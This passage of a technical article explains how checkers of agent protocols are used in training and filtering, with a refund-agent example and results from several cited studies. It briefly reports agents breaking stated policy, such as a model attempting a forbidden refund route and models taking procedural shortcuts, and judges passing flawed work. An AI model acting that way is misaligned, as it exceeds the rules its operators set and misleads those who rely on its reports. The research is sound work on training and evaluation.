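# Checking Agent Outputs Against Protocols During Training to Reduce Invalid Outputs

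## Invalid outputs, protocols and the rates to be compared

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search function or a payment system, reads the result, decides on the next call, and eventually gives a final answer. Its trace is the ordered record of its calls, with their arguments and results, and its final answer. Organisations that use agents usually set rules for the form, order and content of what the agents do. A protocol is a stated set of such rules. An output that breaks the protocol is invalid, even if nobody notices and the answer is right. A checker is a program or model that reports whether an output or trace breaks the protocol.

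During training, developers can use a checker's verdicts to teach the model to produce fewer invalid outputs on its own. After training, they can use the checker for post-hoc filtering, in which the system withholds or regenerates finished outputs that fail the check, without changing the model. How much either use reduces invalid outputs depends on which breaches the checker can detect and which outputs are counted.

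### A refund agent with five rules

Consider an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Its protocol has five rules:

1. Every tool call must parse and must name a tool that exists (the format rule).
2. The agent must check the customer's identity before it issues any refund (the identity rule).
3. The refund must match the amount in the order record (the amount rule).
4. The agent must eventually close every support ticket it opens (the ticket rule).
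5. The reply to the customer must promise nothing beyond company policy (the promise rule).

Real test suites contain similar rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that break policy on the retail desk of τ-bench, a standard set of simulated customer-service conversations. The retail agent must confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before it does anything else, and refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one scripted conversation, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted that refund, although its instructions included the policy.

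### What a checker can decide, and when

The checker can apply the format rule to a single call, regardless of what happened earlier. It parses the call, looks up the tool's name in a list and compares the arguments with the tool's schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts.

Checking the identity rule requires the trace so far. The text of a refund call is the same whether or not the agent has checked the customer's identity, so a checker that reads calls one at a time cannot separate valid refunds from invalid ones. A checker that also reads the earlier calls can decide when the agent proposes the refund, before any money moves. The result still depends heavily on how carefully the rule is written. For order look-ups, Kamath and colleagues require that an earlier identity search succeeded, that the customer it found owns the order, and that the order exists. A looser rule that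 accepted any earlier search would let a customer prove her own identity and then read another customer's order.

A checker can apply the amount rule at the same moment if it has access to the order record, which may never have appeared in the trace. Agent-C, the enforcement system that Kamath and colleagues built, therefore queries the shop's records as part of the check. Its payment condition accepts a refund if the payment method matches the one on record or if the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". The written policy allows a gift card only if the customer already has it, so the formal rule is slightly more permissive than the policy unless the refund tool itself rejects unknown cards. A refund that violates the policy but satisfies the formal rule is a false pass, an invalid output that the checker accepts. The opposite error, a false rejection of a valid output, arises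 just as easily, for instance if the amount check compares text and treats "40" and "40.00" as different sums.

The ticket rule can only be checked at the end of the trace, because until then the agent may still close an open ticket. Omissions of this sort are common. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written manuals into checks that a tool call occurs, does not occur, or comes before another. They ran six models on 285 tasks, five times each, and 76% of the 10,895 failed checks failed because a call was missing. The checker can detect some of these omissions as soon as a dependent call arrives, such as a refund without an identity check. If no later call depends on the missing one, the checker can only record the omission once the agent stops.

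A program cannot fully check the promise rule. Deciding whether a reply such as "you won't have this trouble again" commits the company to something requires reading both the reply and the policy. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) class such cases as judgement-required verification, as distinct from verification by a program or by the state of an environment. They warn that the judge then becomes part of the training data, and that if its prompt and scoring guide stay hidden, an apparent improvement may just be a better fit to that judge's preferences.

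A program can still do part of the work. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests a rule that every file path, function or identifier in an agent's final answer must have appeared in something the agent read. For the refund desk, the equivalent rule would require every sum and date in the reply to appear in a tool result. The study asked agents where functions and classes are located in public code repositories. The program that applied the rule agreed with a language-model judge on 77.6% of traces, mostly because both rarely found an answer to be supported. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.09. The program also passes every refusal, because an answer that names no file path, function or identifier contains nothing for it to check.

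### Ordering rules as formulas

Rules about order need a language that can express before and after, such as linear temporal logic. Its finite-trace version, in which every sequence of events ends, suits agents well. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses it to monitor business processes while they run. The logic adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always A" means that A holds at every step from now to the end. "Eventually A" means that A holds at some step from now on. "A until B" means that B comes at some point and that A holds at every step before it. A weaker form of "until" also allows B never to come, in which case A must hold to the end.

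With these operators two of the refund rules become:

- identity rule: (no refund) weak-until (identity check passed)
- ticket rule: always (ticket opened → eventually ticket closed)

The weak form matters in the identity rule because the strict "until" would require an identity check in every conversation, including those where the customer only wants to know the opening hours.

If the agent opens two tickets and then closes only one, the ticket formula still holds, because a closing follows each opening. AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, avoids this problem by letting variables range over values in the trace, so a rule can say "for every ticket t that the agent opens, the agent eventually closes t". The language's shorthands need care. For example, "Before(X, Y)" compares the first occurrence of X with the first occurrence of Y and fails if either is absent. This does no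 harm in a benchmark whose tasks require both calls. At a refund desk, however, "Before(identity check, refund)" would reject every conversation that rightly ends without a refund. It would also accept a second refund to a different customer whom the agent never checked.

While a trace is running, later steps can still change whether it satisfies a rule, so a monitor needs more values than true and false. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore give each rule one of four states after every step: permanently satisfied, temporarily satisfied, temporarily violated or permanently violated. Suppose the refund agent opens a ticket, checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, issues the refund and closes the ticket. After the agent opens the ticket, the identity rule is temporarily satisfied, because the agent has not issued a refund but could still issue one before the check. The identity check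 makes the rule permanently satisfied. If the refund had come first, the rule would have become permanently violated at that step, because no later check could undo the violation. The ticket rule is temporarily violated while the ticket is open and temporarily satisfied once it is closed. Neither state becomes permanent while the agent runs, because the agent can always open another ticket.

Only a permanent violation justifies stopping a call because the rule is already broken. Elkoussy and Perez use the same criterion. Their system can block a call under a rule only if some partial trace settles the violation whatever comes next, and it checks all other rules at the end. A rule author can make a violation detectable earlier by adding a deadline. "Close the ticket within ten calls" can be decided once ten calls have passed, but it rejects traces that close the ticket on the eleventh.

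Rules that involve arithmetic are harder to monitor. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) extends the logic with arithmetic, and one of its examples can be adapted to refunds. Suppose partial refunds must eventually add up to exactly the order total, and refunded money never comes back. Once the running sum passes the total, the rule is permanently violated, although "eventually equal to the total" still looks achievable on its own. The usual method compiles a formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, and labels each state by what remains reachable from it. Applied unchanged to arithmetic, this method misses such violations because it treats the two numerical conditions as unrelated. Winkler and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after each step into whatever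 remains to be fulfilled and test whether that is still possible. On formulas without arithmetic, their method handled 18% more benchmark cases than the automata, which ran out of time on large formulas but were about twice as fast where both methods succeeded. With arithmetic, the problem is undecidable in general, so no method can return a verdict for every formula. The refund agent's own amount rule avoids this difficulty because it compares two known numbers at a single step.

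### Three invalid rates

A claim that a checker halves invalid outputs can refer to any of three rates. The training invalid rate is the share of invalid outputs among those the agent produces during training. It matters most when the agent acts on real systems during training. The unaided invalid rate is the share among a trained agent's outputs when no checker intervenes, and it measures how well the model itself has learned to produce valid outputs. The delivered invalid rate is the share among the outputs that the system lets through to the user or the outside world.

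Filtering alone lowers the delivered rate of invalid outputs but leaves the unaided rate unchanged. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them invalid, and a filter that never rejects a valid output withholds 80 of the invalid ones. Of the 920 that go out, 20 are invalid, so the delivered rate is 2.2% while the unaided rate is still 10%. Kamath and colleagues report that when Agent-C checked each tool call and made the model try again after a breach, conformance with the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Neither model had learned anything, so about 23% and 16% of their unaided behaviour remained invalid, while the delivered share fell to zero for the rules in the formal specification. A check on tool calls does not cover promises made in the text of a reply.

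The training invalid rate can overstate or understate the trained agent's invalid rate. If the share of invalid attempts falls steadily from 30% at the start of a run to 4% at the end, the training invalid rate is 17%, about four times the trained agent's rate. If the training system instead blocks every invalid call before it runs, every call that runs is valid, but the agent may still propose invalid calls once the block is removed.

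Agents with the same unaided rate can also have very different delivered rates. Suppose two agents each break the protocol in 5% of outputs, one always by misnaming a tool and the other always by promising too much. With a filter that tests only the format rule, the first agent delivers no invalid outputs and the second still delivers 5%. The delivered rates differ because the checker's coverage, the share of invalid outputs that it flags, differs between the two agents. A low delivered rate means little without the number of tasks that the agent still completes, because a filter that lets through only a few harmless replies also produces a low rate.

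Each of these rates depends on whether it is measured per call or per episode. If 2% of calls are invalid and the errors are independent, a 20-call episode has no invalid calls with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about 33% of episodes contain at least one. With 50 calls per episode, the share rises to 64%. Keeping the share under 5% for 20-call episodes would require a per-call rate of about 0.25%.

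Invalid calls are often not independent of one another. With the same 2% of calls invalid and 20 calls per episode, the share of episodes containing an invalid call could be as low as 2%, if every call in those episodes were invalid, or as high as 40%, if no episode contained more than one. Errors seem to cluster. Elkoussy and Perez describe a small model that, before any fine-tuning, cycled through its tools without progress and repeatedly broke the same ordering rules within a trace. An agent can also breach a protocol without making any invalid calls, for example by leaving a ticket open.

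### Validity and correctness

An output's validity does not determine whether its result is correct. If the agent refunds the right amount to the right customer but checks her identity only afterwards, the shop's records end up correct, but the trace is invalid. If it checks her identity, refunds the exact recorded amount of an order she did not ask about, and closes the ticket, it may have followed all five rules and still failed her. Anand and colleagues point out that tests that inspect only the final state cannot establish whether the agent followed the procedure.

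Elkoussy and Perez measured the two properties side by side. Their compliance score is the weighted share of a protocol's rules that a trace satisfies:

compliance score = 1 − (weight of violated rules ÷ weight of all rules)

With five rules of equal weight, a trace with a refund but no identity check scores 0.8. If the identity rule has weight 4 and the others have weight 1 each, the same trace scores 0.5. The trace is invalid in both cases, so an average score does not directly measure the share of valid traces.

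Their benchmark has twelve workflow patterns built from loops, branches and lists, and each task takes between 2 and 50 tool calls. The prompt spells out the procedure, and the tools do fixed integer arithmetic under meaningless names, so an agent needs no outside knowledge. The heaviest rule, with weight 4, requires the full sequence of tools in the right order. The order of particular pairs of calls and the number of calls weigh 3 each, the choice of branch 2, arguments taken from the prompt 1.5 and exact arguments 1. Seven models without special training each made 360 runs with no enforcement:

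| Model | Compliance score | Full-sequence checks passed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 45.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 29.2% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 11.1% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 11.9% | 55.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time with a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B was right only 43.3% of the time with a score of 0.874. A developer who picked between them by their answers would choose the agent that more often ignored the procedure. The column for full sequences also shows that the score overstates how often whole traces were valid. If each trace has one full-sequence check, fewer than one in six of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces can have been fully valid,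 despite its score of 0.735.

Compliance and correctness tended to go together, with a correlation of 0.60 across combinations of model and workflow. Shortcuts may explain the exceptions. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models take them when faithful execution becomes demanding, for instance by sending calls in parallel that should follow one another. With pure arithmetic tools, such a shortcut often leaves the result intact. The benchmark also derives its rules from one reference trace per task, so it may penalise departures that don't matter in practice. At the refund desk, however, the identity rule exists to enforce the order of the calls. Elkoussy and Perez themselves ask how far these profiles carry over to real tools, which can fail or return ambiguous results, and the question remains open.

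### How a model learns from examples and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training changes the numerical weights that determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect outputs that they want the model to imitate, such as traces in which the identity check precedes the refund, and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce them. They can use a checker to select which traces to include.

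Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own attempts at a task. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, receives a reward, a number that expresses how good the attempt was. Training makes rollouts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method, the agent generates several rollouts for the same prompt, and training scores each against the others in the group. If all of them earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

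The reward can come from a comparison with a known answer, a judge, a checker, or a mixture of these. Elkoussy and Perez use a mixture in which their compliance score has half the weight. Li and colleagues write that the same task yields different training data depending on whether feedback applies to the final answer, a single step, one action and its effect, or the whole episode. For example, an agent that issues a refund before the identity check might lose reward for the entire conversation or only for the refund call.

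## Selecting and correcting training examples with a checker

The simplest way to train with a checker is to use its results to choose which examples the model imitates. In selection, the developer keeps the outputs that pass and discards the rest. In correction, the developer also repairs the outputs that fail, checks them again and trains on the repaired versions. Both methods use supervised fine-tuning, without rewards or penalties.

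### How selection works

For the refund agent, one round of selection has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a few thousand practice conversations, several times each, on a copy of the shop's systems.
2. The checker reads every trace and reports whether it breaks a rule.
3. The developer discards the traces that fail.
4. Fine-tuning makes the agent's own messages and tool calls in the remaining traces more likely. Customer messages and tool results serve only as context.

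The developer can then repeat the round with the newly trained agent. Researchers often call this procedure rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In a common variant, a stronger teacher model makes the attempts, and a smaller model learns from those that pass.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Memory*, use a teacher in this way. Their agent manages its own memory with seven operations, such as adding an entry, updating one or bringing back an earlier observation. For each training situation, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 proposes an operation or proposes to change nothing. The proposal can become a training example only if it passes seven checks:

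1. It contains exactly one operation.
2. The situation permits that type of operation.
3. All required arguments are present.
4. Every memory entry or piece of history that it refers to exists.
5. All of these belong to the same training question.
6. The resulting change respects the operation's preconditions. For example, "add" must not duplicate an active entry.
7. The proposal contains no leaked answer, future information or unsupported content.

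Sun and colleagues describe all seven checks as deterministic. The first five resemble the refund agent's format rule. The seventh looks closer to the promise rule, because whether evidence supports a statement usually depends on meaning. The developers discard any proposal that fails instead of trying to repair it.

The study's main results cover task success, planning progress and answer quality. The rate of invalid operations helps choose between two saved versions of the model when both pick the right tool equally often. After the supervised stage, the agent is trained by reinforcement learning, using scores from learned judges. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, the full system averaged 48.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for a version without the judges' scores. Both versions started from the same checked examples, so the comparison does not measure what the seven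 checks contributed.

### The distribution that selection aims at

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let p(x) be the probability that its output passes the check. Discarding the failures leaves the passing outputs in their original proportions, scaled up so that they sum to one:

target(y | x) = π(y | x) ÷ p(x) if y passes, and 0 if y fails

Suppose that for one prompt the agent checks identity first and writes a short reply 60% of the time, checks identity first and writes a long reply 10% of the time, and issues a refund before checking identity 30% of the time. After selection, the first two make up 86% and 14% of the examples. Selection has removed the breach but kept the ratio of short to long valid replies at 6 to 1.

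Hao, He and colleagues (2026) use an objective of this form in *INTERLOCK*. They generate office tasks, each with a folder of files and a private list of acceptance criteria, and fine-tune two Qwen models on their own accepted attempts. Training maximises the average log-probability of the agent's text and tool calls over those attempts. With unlimited attempts and a model flexible enough to fit them perfectly, training would produce the target distribution for each prompt.

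A filter that retries until an output passes delivers the same distribution without any training. The first attempt delivers output y with probability π(y | x). The second happens only if the first fails, so it adds (1 − p(x)) × π(y | x), and later attempts continue the series:

π(y | x) × [1 + (1 − p(x)) + (1 − p(x))² + …] = π(y | x) ÷ p(x)

For any single prompt, perfect selection would reduce the trained agent's invalid rate without a filter to the rate the untrained agent achieves with a filter and unlimited retries. It would go no lower, because breaches that the checker misses enter the training set just as they pass through the filter. With selection, the developer generates the extra attempts during training, so the trained agent needs only one attempt per request, whereas the filter needs 1 ÷ p(x) on average.

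Real training differs from this ideal. The model does not fit the selected examples perfectly, so it still has a small probability of failing. A second round of selection can reduce that probability further, whereas it would change nothing after a perfect first round. The model can also apply behaviour learned on one prompt to another, which a filter cannot do. For example, an agent that learns to check identity in easy conversations may start to do so in difficult ones.

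With agents, selection also depends on luck in the environment. If some simulated customers volunteer their email address and others refuse, selection will keep more traces with cooperative customers. Retrying the whole conversation would reproduce these lucky cases, but a trained agent can only imitate its own side of them and cannot make the next customer cooperate.

### Prompts that the model almost never passes

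Keeping only the outputs that pass the checker yields the fewest training examples for the prompts on which the model most often produces invalid outputs. The table shows this effect for an agent that makes five attempts at each prompt.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Expected training examples | Chance of no example at all | Average attempts for a retrying filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.001% | 1.1 |
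| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 2 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 90% | 50 |

If the practice set has equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the hardest third of the prompts supplies about 1.4% of the examples, so any improvement on those prompts has to come mostly from what the model learns on the other two thirds. A filter also does poorly on these prompts, but it can withhold the output when its retries run out, whereas the trained agent delivers whatever it produces if it runs without a filter.

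The loss is most extreme in the *INTERLOCK* data. The two models each attempted every task five times, and Hao and colleagues kept the 3,278 tasks on which both models had at least one accepted attempt. If either model failed a task all five times, neither training set included that task. Each set contains 8,957 accepted traces, an average of 2.7 per task.

A stronger teacher reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds software workspaces from recorded sessions of coding agents and poses new tasks in them. The teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, solves the tasks, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B learns from the solutions. A separate agent writes tests for each task, and a solution must pass them all. The teacher passed on 72.3% of single-workspace tasks but only 49.2% of harder tasks, which require studying one project and building a matching capability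 into another. Filtering reduced the harder tasks' share of the solutions from about 17% to 12%.

Sampling more solutions to the same tasks may not help much. In an experiment without the filter, Wu and colleagues started with 17,558 tasks, each with one solution, and doubled the data in different ways. Adding a second solution to every task raised the trained model's benchmark score from 53.2% to 53.9%, while adding new tasks in new workspaces instead raised it to 56.0%. Scores vary by two to four points between runs, so even the larger difference is uncertain. Still, a developer who wants more examples of an agent avoiding a rare breach would probably do better to write new practice cases where that breach could occur than to collect more passing solutions to easy cases.

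Another remedy is to set a quota for each decision. Sun and colleagues use 4,000 training examples for each of the eight possible decisions, which are the seven operations and "no change". Half of these examples come from templates built so that the correct decision is known, so even decisions that the teacher seldom gets right meet the quota. Some templates make an invalid operation seem plausible, for instance by presenting a fact that is already in memory. The training target is then always a valid decision, such as "update" or "no change".

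### Evidence on task success

Wu and colleagues compared training on all of the teacher's solutions with training only on those that passed the tests. They measured the average success rate over six runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Before training, the model scored 46.2%.

| Training tasks | All solutions | Passing solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| One workspace | 56.0% (35,100 examples) | 56.4% (25,400 examples) |
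| Two workspaces | 53.2% (7,100 examples) | 55.4% (3,500 examples) |

On the easier tasks, the filter made almost no difference to the score, although it removed more than a quarter of the data. On the harder tasks, the score rose by 2.2 points with half the data. Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks, which is plausible because about half of the unfiltered solutions to those tasks had failed their tests. But the reported spreads are 2.1 and 2.7 points, and if these are standard deviations over the six runs, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of an effect.

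The source of the examples mattered much more than the filter. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the original recorded sessions, its average score over two agent programs fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. When the teacher solved the recovered tasks from scratch, again without filtering, the average rose to 52.1%. Even the two-workspace set in which half of the solutions had failed raised the model's score by seven points, so a solution that fails a test can evidently still contain many useful steps.

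These figures do not carry over directly to invalid outputs, because the study measured task success, not protocol breaches. A coding solution that fails one test out of twenty may otherwise be good practice, but a trace that issues a refund before the identity check demonstrates the order of steps the developer wants to eliminate. Removing such traces could therefore reduce the invalid rate considerably while leaving task success almost unchanged.

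Wu and colleagues also deliberately keep some failures. In training sessions with several rounds of requests, a simulated user complains when the agent's work fails the tests, and the agent tries again. Of the 3,079 sessions they kept, 69.6% contain a failure that the agent later repaired. Such sessions can teach an agent to recover from mistakes. For the refund agent, however, the developer would have to exclude the premature refund from the training loss and keep it only as context. Otherwise fine-tuning would make the agent more likely to issue premature refunds as well as to apologize for them.

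*INTERLOCK* offers a comparison in which only the checker changes. Hao and colleagues gave two judges the same pool of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, the same criteria and the same underlying language model. One judge read a fixed text description of the files before and after the work. The other could open the files and write and run its own verification scripts. Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each judge's selection, with the same training settings:

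| Examples chosen by | AutomationBench | JobBench Main | JobBench Easy | Harvey LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.33 | 14.11 | 54.46 | 73.96 |
| Text-only judge | 13.17 | 15.14 | 56.53 | 75.28 |
| Judge that runs scripts | 18.33 | 18.46 | 61.10 | 77.85 |

AutomationBench tests whether an agent leaves business applications in the required state, JobBench scores professional documents, and Harvey LAB scores legal work. The judge with scripts led on all four measures while writing only 11% more text per attempt. With the text-only judge, the gains were small, and the AutomationBench score fell by the equivalent of about seven tasks out of 600. Whether selection is worth doing can therefore depend on the quality of the checker.

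The better judge still made mistakes. In one payroll task, it passed an attempt on all 29 criteria, although the agent had withheld tax at 19.5% instead of the required 22%. On gross pay of $96, the records showed net pay of $77.28 rather than $74.88. Hao and colleagues found the error in a separate audit of the files. An attempt that passes every criterion normally qualifies as a training example, so fine-tuning on this one would reinforce the wrong rate.

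All of these scores measure task success. The judge inspects the finished files and how they changed, so it can also select traces that reached the right result in a forbidden order.

### How correction works

Correcting failed outputs reduces the shortage of training examples on hard prompts. If the refund agent passes a prompt 2% of the time and the developer can repair 95% of its failures, about 95% of attempts yield a training example instead of 2%. Most examples for such a prompt then contain text from the repair procedure, so the model no longer learns only from outputs it would have produced itself.

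Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, presents a complete system of this kind. The name stands for Capability Achievement via Policy Execution, and the system works as follows:

1. A person writes each requirement as a policy, a short program in a restricted language. The language allows arithmetic, comparisons, counts and tests over all items in a list, and every program in it terminates.
2. The model answers a training prompt.
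3. A parser, which is itself a large language model, converts the answer into a structured record called a PredicateGraph. The record lists the answer's claims, calculations, tool calls, citations and blocks of code.
4. The policies test the record. If the answer passes, it enters the training set unchanged.
5. If the answer fails, the system repairs it, parses the new version and tests it again. The repaired answer enters the training set if it passes, and the system drops it otherwise.
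6. The model is then ready for fine-tuning on the training set, after which the loop starts again with the updated model.

The parser converts free text into a form that simple programs can check. If a policy requires every factual claim to cite one of the supplied documents, the program only has to look for a citation beside each claim in the parser's list. If the parser leaves out an uncited claim, the program can't check it, and the answer may wrongly pass. If the parser misreads a correct number, the policy rejects a valid answer, and the repair may then introduce an error.

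The system has three ways to repair an answer. When the right value is available, the system substitutes it. For example, if a calculation gives 7.095 and the model passes 7.1 to a calculator, the system changes the argument to 7.095. Ball reports that these substitutions succeed 99.7% of the time. When a required element is missing, the system inserts it from a template, with 97.3% success. When the meaning has to change, an unnamed language model rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible, with 94.6% success.

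These repairs suit a single written answer better than a long agent trace. If the refund agent skipped the identity check, a template could insert the missing call, but the trace would have no real result for it. The customer might have failed the check, and then the agent should not have issued the refund. A sound repair would return to the point where the agent broke the protocol, make the correct call in a test system, and let the agent continue from the real result. Ball writes that he has not validated the method on complex multi-turn reasoning.

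### What CAPE achieved

The main experiments cover three tasks whose requirements a program can check once the parser has run. In the arithmetic task, the model solves problems from the GSM8K and MATH collections and must pass exact intermediate values to a calculator. In the code task, it writes Python for problems from MBPP and HumanEval, supplemented with synthetic examples of unsafe patterns, and must avoid those patterns. In the citation task, it answers questions from Wikipedia passages and must support every factual claim with a citation. The training sets contain 24,000 examples for the arithmetic task and 20,000 for each of the other two.

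Ball lists the base model as Llama-4-8B-Instruct and gives every trained method the same computing budget, about 36 hours on eight H100 processors. One comparison method is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Five human annotators voted on each pair. Another comparison method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

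Unlike the studies of task success, *CAPE* measures invalidity directly. The figures are the percentages of outputs that violate the policies when the model answers without help:

| Method | Arithmetic | Code | Citations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 35.1 |
| DPO on human preferences | 10.2 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 8.9 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
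| Constitutional AI, general principles | 7.8 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Constitutional AI, task-specific principles | 5.2 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy verdicts | 4.5 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DPO on policy verdicts | 4.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| CAPE, open-weight parser | 4.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| CAPE, frontier parser | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The open-weight parser was Llama-4-70B and the frontier parser was Claude Opus 4.5. With the frontier parser, CAPE's average violation rate was 81% lower than that of DPO trained on human preferences, while filtering eight attempts per prompt from an untrained model gave a rate of 4.5%. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the CAPE averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. With a random tenth of the training data, the violation rate was still only 4.8%.

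A smaller test, closer to the refund desk example, required models to follow an escalation protocol, a company's rules for passing cases on. A model that received the rules only in its prompt violated them in 34.7% of outputs, compared with 4.2% for a model trained with CAPE.

Correction worked only on properties that the checker could assess. Ball also tried three tasks that require checking meaning, such as whether an argument is sound. With programmed policies, the argument score was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely above the base model's 0.54. With judges trained on explicit scoring guides as the checkers, the score rose to 0.83 after three rounds. That score is a weaker measure than a count of violations because it comes from a learned judge, whose ratings correlated at 0.87 with those of experts.

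### How much of the gain comes from the parser

Ball reports a correlation of 0.94 between the parser's error rate and the violations that remain after training. Each one-percentage-point drop in the error rate went with a drop of about 0.8 points in violations. He concludes that parsing accuracy sets the limit on what the method can achieve, and he gives the frontier parser's error rate as 3.2%. In his pilot studies, CAPE did no better than preference-based training when the parser's accuracy was below 85%, but it was consistently better above 90%.

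Part of this relationship could come from how violations were measured. If the parser that prepared the training data also graded the test answers, its grading mistakes would count as violations by the model. A better parser would then lower the reported violation rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The frontier variant may also have used a stronger model to rewrite failed answers, which would improve the training examples for a reason unrelated to parsing.

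The comparison with rival methods also depends on the parser. Two rivals learn from the same policy verdicts as CAPE, one through reinforcement learning and the other through DPO. Ball attributes the gap between them and CAPE's frontier-parser result to the correction loop, but he names the parser only for the two CAPE rows. If the rivals used the open-weight parser, they should be compared with CAPE's 5.6% result. DPO, at 5.8%, then trails by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between CAPE's own training runs. If they used the frontier parser, DPO trails by 3.3 points, and correction explains much of the gap.

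This doubt matters less for the advantage over DPO on human preferences, because even the open-weight variant had fewer than half as many violations. That result supports training on explicit rules when the goal is compliance with those rules. It does not show that repairing failures is better than discarding them, because none of the rival training methods fine-tunes the model only on its own passing answers.

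Ball is the paper's only author and works at Superficial Labs, the company that publishes the system. The company released the policies, the format of the structured record and the training settings, but not the full training data or the trained models. Outsiders can therefore follow the training procedure but cannot check the reported rates on the original models. A more informative experiment would use one parser for every method, grade the test answers independently of that parser, and include a model trained only on answers that passed without repair.

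## Using the check as a reward

Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from outputs that fail the check as well as those that pass, whereas selection and correction train it only on those that pass. To use the checker for reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide how to turn a list of kept and broken rules into a single reward.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

GRPO turns the checker's scores for a group of rollouts into advantages, which measure how far each score lies above or below the group's average:

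advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the text and tool calls in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative advantage. An advantage further from zero has a stronger effect.

Suppose the refund agent attempts the same conversation four times, and each rollout earns half a point for keeping the identity rule and half a point for keeping the ticket rule:

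| Rollout | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Checks identity, refunds, closes the ticket | 1 | 1.41 |
| Checks identity, refunds, leaves the ticket open | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refunds without an identity check, closes the ticket | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refunds without an identity check, leaves the ticket open | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, so the variance is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. Dividing each score's deviation from the mean by 0.354 gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training therefore neither encourages nor discourages the two rollouts that scored 0.5, even though in one of them the agent sends money to a customer whose identity it never checked. If the identity rule counted for three quarters of the score, the four scores would be 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the advantages would be 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training would then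 discourage the unchecked refund even when the agent closes the ticket.

GRPO computes advantages relative to the group, so it can reinforce invalid behaviour. If the best rollout had also left its ticket open, the scores would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with advantages of 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Training would make the first three more likely because the fourth scored lower, even though all four are invalid and selection would have discarded them.

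Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If two rollouts in a group score 0.9 and the other two score 1.0, their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. A rule with a tiny weight can therefore have a strong effect when the rollouts in a group differ only on that rule.

Developers usually limit how much one update can change the model. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) uses a common form of clipping. The training objective stops improving once a good rollout is 20% more likely than under a reference copy of the model, or a bad one is 20% less likely. Many developers also add a small penalty for drifting from the reference copy.

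### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

The formula shows why a group with identical scores teaches the model nothing: each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

With a pass-or-fail reward, such groups are common at both extremes of difficulty. If each of K independent rollouts passes with probability p, the chance that all of them score the same is:

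pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ

With 16 rollouts and a 2% chance of passing, there is a 72% chance that all the rollouts get the same reward and provide no learning signal. Reinforcement learning therefore struggles, as selection does, on prompts that the agent almost never passes. With a 99% chance of passing, the figure is 85%, so training also slows down when only rare breaches remain. When exactly one of the 16 rollouts does breach the protocol, it counts heavily, with an advantage of −3.87 compared with 0.26 for each of the others.

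With partial credit, fewer groups have identical rewards, because invalid rollouts may break different numbers of rules. However, some updates will then favour the invalid rollout that breaks the fewest rules.

### Four reward designs

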